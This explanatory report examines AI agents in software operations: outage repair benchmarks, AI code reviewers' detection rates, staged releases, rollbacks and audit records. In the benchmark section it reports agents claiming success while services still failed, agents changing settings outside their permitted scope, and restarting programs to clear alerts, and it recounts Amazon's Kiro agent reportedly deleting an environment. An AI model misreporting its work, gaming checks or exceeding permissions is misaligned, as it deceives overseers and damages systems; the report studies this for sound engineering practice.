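Barrak and colleagues matched 2,645 pairs of agent and human pull requests from the same projects and found that agents introduced wasteful or hard-to-maintain designs, such as oversized servers, about as often as people did. Agents introduced at least one in 10.4% of their pull requests, and people in 10.3%.

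### Fixes that AI systems propose during an outage

During an outage, engineers may be tempted to accept a fix that works without asking why it works. Clark and colleagues gave three agents, running on models from early 2026, 90 faults in live test systems and asked each agent for a diagnosis and then a repair. Depending on the agent and model, 38% to 73% of diagnoses and 40% to 79% of repairs were correct.

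After a wrong diagnosis, agents still repaired the system in 22% to 62% of cases. Sometimes they had detected that the fault persisted and revised the diagnosis. In other cases they recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy without finding the cause. Such a remedy may be welcome during an urgent incident, but the team should treat the fault as unexplained. Clark and colleagues also report that in an older benchmark, an agent could "solve" eight of 18 problems by repeatedly restarting programs, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place.

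*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) used a stricter test of repair. Agents had an hour to fix one of 20 faults in realistic business software. A repair counted only if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the fix survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent had changed nothing outside its permitted scope. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 64.3% of trials. Across all ten models, 1,948 of 3,000 trials failed, many for more than one reason.

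| What went wrong | Share of failed trials |
|---|---|
| The original fault or the damage it had done remained | 42% |
| The repair did not last | 40% |
| The agent reported success while the service was still outside its limits | 39% |
| The agent changed a setting it was not permitted to change | 23% |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 16% |

A company that builds such tests led the work, and 20 tasks can't represent all outages. The kinds of failure are still informative, because an engineer watching only the alert could have missed most of them. In 549 of the 595 trials where agents applied only part of the correct fix, they reported that they had finished.

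Tian and colleagues tested agents in much harder conditions, with about 60 faults in an hour and around six active at once. Some of the faults came from code changes that had passed the usual automated checks. The best method, a fixed set of rules without AI, repaired only 2.4% of the faults before they ended. With one agent, users experienced 1.5 times as much degraded service as when nobody intervened. The agents ran on cheaper models and had under two minutes per turn, so stronger agents would probably do better.

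### Accepting a fix under pressure

Suppose the shop's checkout fails on a busy evening because it has run out of database connections. Each of its four servers can open up to 50, and an agent proposes raising the limit to 200 per server. The explanation is plausible, customers are leaving, and the engineer on duty can apply the change immediately. But the database accepts only 400 connections in total, and the refund and warehouse programs need 60 of them. Under the proposed limit, the checkout servers could take all 400 and stop refunds as well. A limit of 80 per server would leave enough for both programs.

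The engineer needs a procedure that takes minutes:

1. Save the current settings and stop all other changes. If the fault began just after a release and undoing that release is safe, do that first.
2. Ask which measurement supports the diagnosis, and what should improve if it is right.
3. Ask what else uses the resource that the fix alters. Run a dry run if the tool has one.
4. Get a second person's approval for anything that deletes data, widens permissions or can't be undone.
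5. Apply the smallest version that could work, and watch the service under real traffic for a period chosen in advance. Make no further changes in that time.
6. Put the fix into the infrastructure files and through ordinary review the next day. Otherwise the next dry run will propose removing it.

The trials by Fu and colleagues give some support to the fifth step. Once an agent had made every correct change, it succeeded 69.6% of the time if it made no further changes and 53.0% if it made more. Harder faults may explain part of that gap. None of these studies tested whether a procedure like this helps human engineers in a real outage.

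### The AWS interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, an AWS tool that shows customers their cloud spending stopped working. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the 13-hour interruption began after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed the usual second approval.

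Amazon disputes the cause and attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role that granted wider permissions than intended. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the company had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

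The two sides also disagree about an earlier incident, which employees linked to another Amazon AI tool. Amazon first told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the earlier incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

The accounts of the December event conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro made the changes, and the employees' complaint about missing approval is also about access controls. We don't know whether an engineer working by hand would have chosen to delete the environment, but a narrower role or a second approval could have stopped the deletion either way. Amazon introduced its peer-review rule because of this cloud incident.

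Configuration changes can cause far larger outages without any AI. In November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a global outage after a change to database permissions. The new permissions caused a query to return duplicate entries, which pushed a file used to detect automated traffic past a fixed size limit. Servers around the world received the file within minutes, and the program that read it crashed. TechRadar's *Your cloud vendors are shipping AI-generated code. More outages are coming*, an opinion article by the co-founder of a monitoring company, acknowledges that nobody classed the outage as an AI coding failure.

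Anyone reviewing that change would have seen a reasonable edit to database permissions, and an access analysis would have confirmed that it granted what its author intended. The fault was in a program that assumed the query would never return duplicates. Cloudflare could have caught it by applying the change to a copy with realistic data, or by checking the generated file's size before sending it to every server.

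## Using a second AI system as reviewer

The program that crashed at Cloudflare was outside the diff, and few human reviewers have time to search every program that a change might affect. An AI reviewer can do some of that searching in minutes. The simplest AI reviewer is a language model that receives the diff in a single request. A review agent also receives the pull request's title and description, a copy of the repository, and tools for searching it and running code. It returns a list of findings, usually ranked by severity, each with a location in the code, a description of the problem and often a proposed replacement.

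In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that review agents based on ten models spent 75% of their turns reading and searching and only 8% running code. A team that adds an AI reviewer therefore still needs its tests and dry runs.

The AI reviewer can advise a person who still reads the change. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred a finished AI review at the start to asking an assistant questions as they went. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The AI reviewer can also screen changes before human review. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) proposes that a model review every change and a designated person then decide which ones need human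 review. Finally, the AI system can approve changes itself, as Meta's RADAR does for some low-risk ones.

A missed defect does the least harm when the AI system only advises, because the human reviewer may still find it. When the system filters which changes people review, or approves changes itself, a miss can mean that nobody reads the faulty change.

### How many defects AI reviewers find

In the largest of the recent tests, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects and gave agents the pull request that introduced each one. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and developers had found the other half afterwards. Three language models judged whether an agent's findings included the known bug, and their judgments matched the researchers' almost perfectly on 40 samples.

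The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases. The figure for Opus 4.6 was 47.7% about five months earlier. An Opus 5 review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 on average. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells the Copilot tool that ran the agents, so the figures are partly the vendor's own.

Three other evaluations found much lower rates. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) covers four review tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) covers eight agents and a commercial product, Google's Gemini Code Assist. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether models could find planted errors.

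| Evaluation | Defects | Source of the right answers | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 bugs in open-source projects | Developers had confirmed and fixed each bug | 71.9% |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Issues raised by human reviewers | Tests based on the reviewers' comments | About 40% |
| Pereira and colleagues | 174 bugs from SWE-bench Verified | Developers' later fixes | About 33% |
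| Song | 150 planted errors in code, tutorials and talks | A record made when planting them | About 40% |

Newer models probably explain much of the gap between the first and third rows. Both groups tested GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025. It found 33.4% of the bugs that had escaped human review in Yang and colleagues' data, and 33.7% of the bugs in the other set, all of which had also escaped human review. But 71.9% is probably still too high for defects in general, because these sets of real bugs leave out the ones nobody has found yet.

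False alarms are harder to measure. Yang and colleagues did not count them. They checked only whether one of the findings was the known bug, and Opus 5 returned about six findings per change. Pereira and colleagues had language models judge whether each comment was useful. The models judged 78.0% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Sensible advice about style counted as useful, so a team that chooses a tool because its comments seem reasonable may get one that misses most defects. In Song's experiment, 65% to 79% of findings matched no planted error, though some of these may have been real defects.

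In the study by Yang and colleagues, AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs and bugs visible in the diff, and did worse on large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of file, and bug fixes. An AI reviewer could find the missing payment check in the shop's warehouse change from the deleted lines alone, but it would have to learn that digital goods weigh 0 to find the wrong fee for e-books.

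This difference matters for most companies. On two large private repositories, the agents' detection rates fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those repositories were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. This lower visibility accounts for about a fifth of the gap in detection rates. Models may also have seen some of the open-source projects during training, but not the private code.

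Agents based on the six strongest models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do.

### What developers do with AI comments

Zhong and colleagues tracked specific code suggestions in their 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. But the AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people only 25,673, so each group contributed about 14,500 adopted ones. Developers left about 73,000 AI suggestions unused, compared with about 11,000 from people.

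An unadopted suggestion isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply and found that the suggested code was incorrect in 28.7% of cases and unnecessary in 16.4%. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the AI reviewer had probably found something worth changing. The data end in November 2025, before the large improvement that Yang and colleagues measured.

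Too many weak comments can also make people stop reading the good ones. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said the first versions of a review bot were so noisy that people were going to ignore them. Some teams in the study reduced their use of AI review for this reason.

### Why two reviews may add less than they seem to

Suppose a human reviewer catches 40 of every 100 defects and an AI reviewer catches 60. If their misses are independent, the AI reviewer is as likely to catch a defect the human missed as one the human caught. It therefore catches 60% of the 60 the human missed, or 36, and together they catch 76.

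Now suppose the AI reviewer finds everything the human finds. Forty of its 60 discoveries are duplicates, so the pair catches only 60 defects, and the human review adds nothing to detection. The general rule is:

```
combined rate = human rate
              + (1 - human rate) × AI rate on defects the human missed
```

A team needs to know what share of the bugs missed by human reviewers the AI reviewer catches, which is usually lower than the AI's overall rate. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught but only 64.2% of those they had missed. The researchers reported a combined rate of 82.1%, which is the 50% that humans caught plus 64.2% of the half they missed. If the AI's misses had been independent of the humans' misses, the combined rate would have been 86.0%. The human rate was 50% because of how the researchers chose the bugs, so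 it doesn't show how many bugs human reviewers usually catch.

Some overlap is likely because bugs that depend on code far from the diff are hard for both people and agents to catch. The shop would lose more than four percentage points if its most expensive faults were mainly of this kind.

### Whether models share blind spots

The AI reviewer might also miss the author's mistakes, especially if the same model wrote the change, which is common. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own code.

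In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on their own mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 coding puzzles. Each model then reviewed both sets of programs without running them and returned a final version of each program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Faulty programs fixed | Working programs broken |
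|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed almost two thirds of its own faulty programs, so a model can find many of its own mistakes on a second look, though some of those fixes may have been luck on a second attempt. Claude fixed five more of GPT-5.5's programs than GPT-5.5 did, but Claude was also the stronger programmer, so the result doesn't show that being a different model helped. GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's faults than Claude did, and it broke 13 working programs. The reviewers had to return a complete program, which may have encouraged needless rewriting. An AI reviewer that only comments can't break anything unless somebody applies its suggestions.

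In Song's experiment, a mixed pair of models found more errors than two reviews by the model that wrote the material, but the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, the writer, together found 42.7% of the planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. That pair would have found about 64% if the two models' misses had been independent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant. Song also admits that he can't verify some of the Claude records. Claude had planted the errors itself, so they weren't mistakes it had made unknowingly.

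Yang and colleagues compared reviewers of similar strength, which gives a clearer answer. One review by GPT-5.6 Sol found about 57% of the bugs. Pooling three of its reviews raised this to about 61%, and pooling reviews by three different models raised it to about 60%. A single GPT-5.6 Sol review found about 63% when the model was asked for a more comprehensive list of findings, at about the same cost as an ordinary review. The same request made little difference to Opus 5, which already reported more. The experiment didn't pair reviewers with code they had written, so it didn't test whether a reviewer shares the author's errors.

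The evidence so far favours a strong reviewer with good instructions over a different brand of model. The instructions should also supply facts the author lacked. If an engineer's request doesn't mention that digital goods weigh 0, any company's model may miss the error if it sees only the request and the diff. Yang and colleagues recommend giving review agents this kind of project knowledge, but they didn't measure how much it helps.

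### Whether AI review frees people to look deeper

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes a controlled experiment with 29 professional developers. Those who started with an AI review accepted most of its findings and tended to concentrate on the places it had flagged instead of searching for problems elsewhere. They found more minor issues than developers without an AI review, but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. These results are less encouraging than the argument, often made by supporters of AI review, that it catches routine faults and leaves people free to think about design and purpose. The experiment used an older model. A better one would direct attention to more important places, but the reviewer might still neglect the rest of the diff.

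Field data don't show the promised benefit either. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many AI comments but took longer on average to close pull requests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, fewer changes received human review as automated review spread, though the counts can't show that one caused the other.

In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 46% of developers worried that overreliance on AI would make reviews shallower. Participants had found helpful ways to deal with the other main difficulties, such as imprecise comments, but not with this one. Rahman and colleagues call for controlled studies of whether reviewers defer too readily to AI systems.

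Deference to the AI review can reduce or even outweigh the benefit of adding it. Suppose a human reviewer who catches 40% of defects alone catches only 20% when relying on the AI review, and that the two reviewers' misses are independent. If the AI reviewer catches 60%, the pair catches 68%, still far more than the human did alone. But if the AI reviewer catches only 20%, the pair catches 36%, and the team would have been better off without it.

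AI findings also take time to check. The shop's reviewers have 13 hours and 20 minutes a week for 40 standard changes. Checking the first five findings on each change, at three minutes per finding, would take ten of those hours. Checking only the first three would take six hours, but in the tests by Yang and colleagues it would have lowered Opus 5's detection rate from 71.9% to 63.3%. It would be better for submitters to deal with the findings before asking for a human review. The human reviewer can then read the diff and write down any concerns before opening the AI review. That order should reduce the reviewer's tendency to focus on the flagged lines, but none of these studies tested it.

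### Finding defects without understanding the change

As with RADAR, the team learns nothing about a change from an AI approval, even if the AI reviewer has found every defect. Human reviewers spend part of their effort understanding the change. In Zhong and colleagues' data, questions meant to clarify a change made up 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code. People also used 4% to 6% of their comments to share knowledge about the project. AI reviewers rarely did this, and more than 95% of their comments were about defects or improvements.

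Consulting another model may solve the immediate problem but still leave engineers unable to explain the change. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports on software engineering students who had lost track of their own code and turned to a second AI model when the first couldn't help. Sometimes this worked, but it did not restore their understanding of the code. These accounts come from students, and professional teams may have more people who know the system.

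AI systems can still help a reviewer understand a change. Developers in *Level Up!* used them to explain pull requests and decide where to look first. An explanation is useful if the reviewer checks it against the code and can then answer questions about the change without it, though an approval doesn't require the reviewer to do either.

### Choosing a use for each level of risk

The best use of an AI reviewer depends on what happens after it misses something.

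| Use | Low-risk change, such as a label in an internal chart | High-risk change, such as payment settings |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Safe, but a person spends time on a change that may not need it | Adds a search for defects while people still read the whole change |
| Filter | Saves time if people also read a random sample | A miss can remove the only person likely to notice the fault |
| Approver | Reasonable if a rollback leaves nothing to repair | A miss can cause lasting harm, and nobody has to understand the change |

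Yang and colleagues would let AI systems work without human review only on narrow changes with minor consequences. Pereira and colleagues say that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide what to merge, though their advice is based on weaker models. The case for automatically approving low-risk changes requires only that an AI reviewer do better than the hurried glance people often give such changes, even if it does worse than a careful person.

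At the shop, an AI system could therefore approve changes in the automatic tier and advise submitters in the other two. Close-tier changes should get the strongest AI reviewer available, as well as their two human reviewers. Reviewing all 124 weekly changes at $2.97 each would cost about $370, much less than the engineers' time costs.

The AI reviewer may also move a change to a higher tier, for example if it finds that the refund program reads the same settings, but it should not be able to move a change to a lower tier. Opus 5 missed more than a third of the bugs that had escaped human reviewers, so an AI review with no findings is poor evidence that a payment change is safe.

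## Releasing the change in stages and undoing it

Some faulty changes will pass every test and every reviewer. In a staged release, the team sends a small share of traffic to the new version, leaves the rest on the old one, and increases the share if measurements stay normal. If they don't, the team sends all traffic back to the old version, which is called a rollback. The team can do this without understanding the change, but a staged release only works if the fault affects something the team measures and the rollback also undoes the harm.

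### How large to make the first stage

Suppose a website receives a million requests an hour and sends 1% of them, or 10,000 an hour, to the new version. The new version has a fault that makes 1 request in 10,000 fail. The chance of seeing at least one failure is:

```
after 1 hour:   1 - 0.9999^10,000 = 63%
after 3 hours:  1 - 0.9999^30,000 = 95%
```

The table compares this first stage with larger ones and with a fault that makes every request fail for the ten minutes it takes someone to react.

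| Share on the new version | Time for a 95% chance of seeing the rare fault | Failed requests in ten minutes if everything fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 hours | about 1,700 |
| 10% | 18 minutes | about 17,000 |
| 100% | under 2 minutes | about 167,000 |

A small first stage greatly reduces the harm from a fault that affects everyone. It helps less with a rare fault because, whatever the size of the stage, the team needs enough requests to expect about three failures before it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It makes sense to start small and then widen the release quickly enough to find rarer faults.

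Small companies have a harder problem because faults take longer to appear when there is less traffic. If the online shop takes 200 payments an hour and sends 5% of them to the new version, that version handles ten an hour. The shop would need to run it for about 300 hours, or twelve and a half days, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 payment in 1,000.

### How long to wait

Failures caused by the fault can be hard to tell from ordinary errors. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 fails even without the fault, for reasons such as dropped connections. The 1% stage then has ten ordinary errors an hour, and the fault adds one. After 40 hours there would be about 440 errors instead of 400, but the ordinary count itself typically varies by about 20 either way. An alarm set at 440 would rarely stop a sound release, but it would miss the fault half the time. An alarm that stopped sound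 releases just as rarely would need almost six days of data to catch the fault 95% of the time.

Sorting errors by message can shorten the wait. If the fault produces a message that the old version never produced, one occurrence is enough to detect it, and the three-hour figure applies again.

The wait should also include the conditions most likely to cause trouble, such as the evening peak or a month-end job. Large companies differ widely in how long they take to release a change. The blog post *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amazon starts on one machine, waits hours between steps and takes most of a week to release a change everywhere. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, gives a change to 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users for six hours each, so everyone has it after a day.

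When a change is a repair, waiting prolongs the problem it is meant to fix. In the abstract of the QCon San Francisco talk *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), two Netflix employees argue that halting releases leaves bugs and security holes in place and builds up a backlog that later goes live all at once. A team therefore needs a faster route for urgent fixes. That route should still have a first stage, since a fix written in a hurry is more likely to be wrong.

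### Stop conditions and who may override them

A stop condition is a rule, set before release, that halts the release or starts a rollback when a measurement crosses a limit. Engineers should compare measurements of the new and old versions over the same hours, because a Friday evening differs from a Monday morning. Netflix makes this comparison statistically instead of having someone watch a screen, according to paddo.

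Error counts alone would miss most of the faults in the shop's earlier changes. A double charge produces two successful payments, and shipping an unpaid order produces no error either. The 5-euro fee for e-books raises income per order, so a rule that reacts only to falling income would not catch it. The shop should also count charges per order and shipments per payment, and stop the release if either number rises or falls.

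More measurements bring more false alarms. If a team watches 20 independent measurements and each has a 1% chance of crossing its limit by accident, false alarms will stop about 18% of good releases. Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, also about 18%. As paddo points out, Stripe never disclosed how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

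Engineers who see frequent false alarms learn to override stops, much as people who see repeated permission prompts learn to click "approve". Anyone on duty should be able to stop a release, but only someone other than the submitter, preferably from the team that owns the affected system, should be able to restart one after an automatic stop. That person should write down what crossed the limit and why it is harmless. If nobody can do so, the release should stay stopped. This will often happen with an opaque change, because deciding that a surprising measurement is harmless requires knowing what the change should have done.

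### Feature switches and rollback

A feature switch, or feature flag, is a setting that turns new code on or off while the program runs. The shop could release its payment retries switched off, turn them on for 5% of customers, and turn them off again within seconds. paddo notes that a switch helps only if somebody built it in beforehand, since adding one during an outage requires the release the team is trying to avoid. The old code must also still work. If the new version has deleted a database column that the old code reads, turning the switch off causes a second failure. Flipping a switch is also a configuration change, and doing it for every customer at once skips the staged release.

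Without a switch, the team has to put the previous version back on the servers. This is often quick when the faulty change is recent. On 11 June 2026, a new release disrupted the Microsoft 365 admin centre. According to Microsoft's notice *MO1387691* (2026), the rollback was complete just under two hours after the fault began.

Large systems can take longer to restore even when engineers know which version to return to. In October 2025, a configuration change disrupted Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for about eight hours. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* reports that Microsoft restored the "last known good" configuration slowly to avoid overloading servers as they came back. A software bug had disabled the checks that should have blocked the change. Bugs can also make staging fail. In an earlier incident, described in TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped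 working this week*, a bug in Microsoft's release system sent an update to every group of servers at once instead of to the first test group.

### Faults that the early stages don't show

Some faults depend on load, so a stage with little traffic may not reveal them. When 1% of traffic uses the shop's new retry settings, a slow payment company receives at most 3% more requests than usual and can probably handle them, but it can receive four times the usual number once all traffic uses the settings. A team can partly compensate by pausing at 50% during a busy period, or by measuring requests per payment instead of waiting for a failure.

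Slow data corruption can go unnoticed for weeks. Suppose a change to an online shop's software drops the house number from 1 delivery address in 10,000. The program runs normally, and by the time enough parcels have gone astray for anyone to notice, the release has long since reached every customer. Rolling back the program stops further damage but leaves the bad addresses in the database. Restoring a backup from before the release would erase every order since. The shop can repair the addresses only if it kept the originals.

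Gradual loss of quality is also hard to measure. In April 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its coding agent to three changes, one of which was an instruction to write less. The company had tested that instruction internally for several weeks and found no regressions. paddo concludes that showing a change to 5% of users for six hours is useless if the problem only shows up in complaints three weeks later.

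A security hole may produce no unusual measurements until someone exploits it. If an agent gives the invoice program permission to delete every stored file, invoices still print correctly at every stage. Releasing the change to a few servers first doesn't limit the possible damage much, because an intruder needs only one server with the new permissions to delete everything.

Other changes can't be undone. A rollback can't recall an email or recover a deleted database, and a company can't roll back an app on its customers' phones. paddo advises adding the new thing before removing the old one, and keeping both working long enough to reverse the decision. For deletions, the shop could first block access to the data for a month, so that any forgotten program that still needs the data fails while the data still exists.

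### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

A change can pass every stage of its release and still fail months later. In one well-documented case, such a change caused an outage on 12 November 2026 that cut most users off from Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, and disrupted services that depend on it, such as Outlook and Copilot. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause, as Reuters reported in CNA's *Exclusive-Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show*, so the outage is not evidence that AI-written changes are dangerous. Microsoft's statement doesn't establish who or what wrote the faulty code.

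The faulty change was a fix for the gateway servers that direct traffic to Microsoft 365. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes the account of Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible. Microsoft released the fix in stages over several weeks in July, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Under certain loads, however, it made parts of a Windows process wait for one another until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on new machines with many processor cores, but Microsoft had run its load tests mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores.

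According to Microsoft's final report, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, nearly 14% of gateway capacity was out of service while Microsoft deployed a new version. About 15 hours before the outage, a routing problem moved traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, onto the gateway that Exchange Online used. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak. When a server failed, its traffic moved to the others and made them fail too. More than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive at the worst point.

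Microsoft engineers tried to fix the outage by rolling back recent updates, but this had no effect because the fault was months old, Day reported in *Microsoft bug undetected in data centres since July triggered global outage*. Lamanna wrote that the usual rollback and feature flags could not quickly revert the July change, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour. They took three hours to establish that the problem was missing servers and not a surge in traffic, and 15 hours to start reversing the change. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the patch, restart it again and return it to use, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

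A longer first stage would probably not have helped, since the change had already run everywhere for three months, but load tests on the newest machines might have. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planned remedies include smaller failure zones and divided gateway capacity. These address a limit of staging, which contains the damage from a change only until the release is complete. A permanent division between groups of servers still protects customers in November from a change made in July.

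### Finding the cause when nobody understood the change

During an outage, engineers list recent changes and rule out those that can't explain the symptoms. If nobody knows what a change affects, they can't rule it out, and they also have to work out under pressure whether removing it would break anything else.

Engineers can sometimes find the responsible change by elimination. They test the version from the middle of the suspect period, see whether it fails, and repeat with the half that must contain the change. The shop makes 124 changes a week, or 1,736 in 14 weeks, and 11 such tests would isolate the responsible one. But every test has to recreate the conditions that trigger the fault. If the fault needs peak traffic, new machines and a loss of capacity all at once, the engineers must understand a good deal about it before they can begin.

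There is little direct evidence on how much longer repair takes when engineers cannot fully explain a change. Oertel and colleagues found that errors took longer to find in AI-assisted code, but they studied short functions rather than live systems.

The closest field evidence comes from Meta. *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises internal figures that Reuters obtained. Over a year, code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220%, major technical and security incidents by 40%, and the time employees spent fixing those incidents by 70%. If the incident and repair-time figures cover the same incidents, the average incident took about 21% more staff time than before. If the code-change and incident figures cover the same systems, incidents per change fell by more than half.

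Both calculations are rough. A Russian summary of the investigation, *Meta рассматривала сокращение команд на 60% ради перехода на ИИ* (2026), reports that repair time increased by "up to" 70%. It adds that internal posts attributed the incidents to the actions of AI agents and that Meta declined to comment. Those actions may have included more than writing code. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026) reports that Meta also laid off 10% of its employees in May and reorganised many teams. Losing people who knew the systems could slow repairs regardless of who or what wrote the code.

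Vendor surveys are weaker evidence. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 200 engineering leaders in June 2026, and 78% reported more production incidents traceable to AI-generated code. This doesn't show that AI-written code fails more often, because if AI's share of a company's changes rises from 25% to 75%, incidents traceable to AI will triple even if its code is as reliable as before. The 78% also includes every leader who reported an increase, whether it was one incident or fifty. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, found that changes merged without review rose by 31.3% across 22,000 developers. paddo, who reports both figures, cautions that neither company linked reviewed changes to later failures.

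AI can also contribute to outages without writing the faulty code. According to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*, several large organisations had outages within days of Microsoft's, mostly after upgrades went wrong. The article attributes this partly to AI tools that find security flaws faster than before, which means companies must release far more fixes. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in one monthly update, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

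### Whether fast recovery can replace understanding

In *The fix-forward trap* (2026), Brent Chapman, a consultant on incident management, makes a good case for undoing a change first and explaining the failure later. He argues that responders often keep customers waiting for hours because their repair always seems almost ready. If an outage began shortly after a release, rolling back usually restores service before anyone has found the bug. That doesn't necessarily mean engineers can skip understanding a change beforehand if they can undo it in minutes.

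That is right for many changes. If a label in an internal chart is wrong, someone will notice and a rollback will leave nothing to repair, so an hour spent understanding the change would be wasted. Stripe uses automatic rollbacks and its reliability stayed above 99.999%, which suggests that the approach can also work in a critical system. But Stripe measures its releases closely, and the figures don't show how well its engineers understood the changes.

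The argument depends on the fault being visible soon after release. In the June incident, Microsoft could roll back a recent release within two hours. In November, it had to find the cause first, and being able to roll back recent changes didn't help. Even when recovery is fast, a team still needs to know what a rollback leaves behind. Before releasing an opaque change, somebody must at least know what data it alters, what it sends to other organisations, and which measurement would reveal harm. A team that knows these things often doesn't need to know why the agent chose one design over another.

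If the shop's payment retries caused repeated charges, a full release at 200 payments an hour could produce 600 extra charges in an hour. Releasing the new settings to 5% of customers would limit that to 30, which staff could refund by hand the same evening if someone had compared charges with orders.

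## Keeping a record for audit and measuring whether review works

Suppose that six months after the online shop released its payment retries, an accountant finds that several customers paid twice for one order, and asks whether the retries caused this and whether anyone had considered the risk. The engineer who submitted the change may have left, and the agent's working context disappeared when its session ended. The shop can answer only if it kept a provenance record, a stored account of who or what wrote the change, what instructions it was written from, who checked it, and how.

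### What an auditor needs to reconstruct

The record should begin with the exact request, because the diff doesn't show what anyone wanted. It should name the agent and its model version, since a provider's update can alter an agent's behaviour, and list the instructions and files the agent had. The auditor also needs to know what people edited afterwards, which checks the team ran and with what results, and what each approver claims to have verified. A record for the payment settings could look like this:

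```
Change        Payment timeout 30 -> 5 seconds, retries 0 -> 3 (version 4f2c91)
Request       "Fix the checkout page. It hangs when the payment company is slow."
Author        Coding agent, release 3.2, with the exact model version
Context       Project instructions (version 118), payment settings,
              web server settings
Human edits   Submitter rewrote the description, left the settings alone
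Checks        All 412 tests passed
              One order sent twice to the payment company's test system: one charge
              Load test: not run
Submitter     Keeps 4 x 5 seconds because the web server ends pages after
              25 seconds (limit found in its configuration file)
Approval 1    Payments engineer, version 4f2c91: "Every attempt carries the
              same order number. I traced it through the code."
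Approval 2    Refunds engineer, version 4f2c91: "Refunds read these settings
              too. I tested a repeated refund."
Not verified  Whether the live payment company ignores repeats, as its
              test system does
Session       Full transcript, restricted access, deleted after 12 months
```

The "not verified" entry helps the accountant most. The test system charged a repeated order only once, but nobody confirmed that the live system does the same, so the investigation can start there.

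Tools can fill in most of these fields, but people have to write the claims. Rahman and colleagues recommend that review tools show where a change came from and separate AI-generated claims from evidence that a person has validated. Here the reason for the five-second limit appears under the name of the submitter, who checked it.

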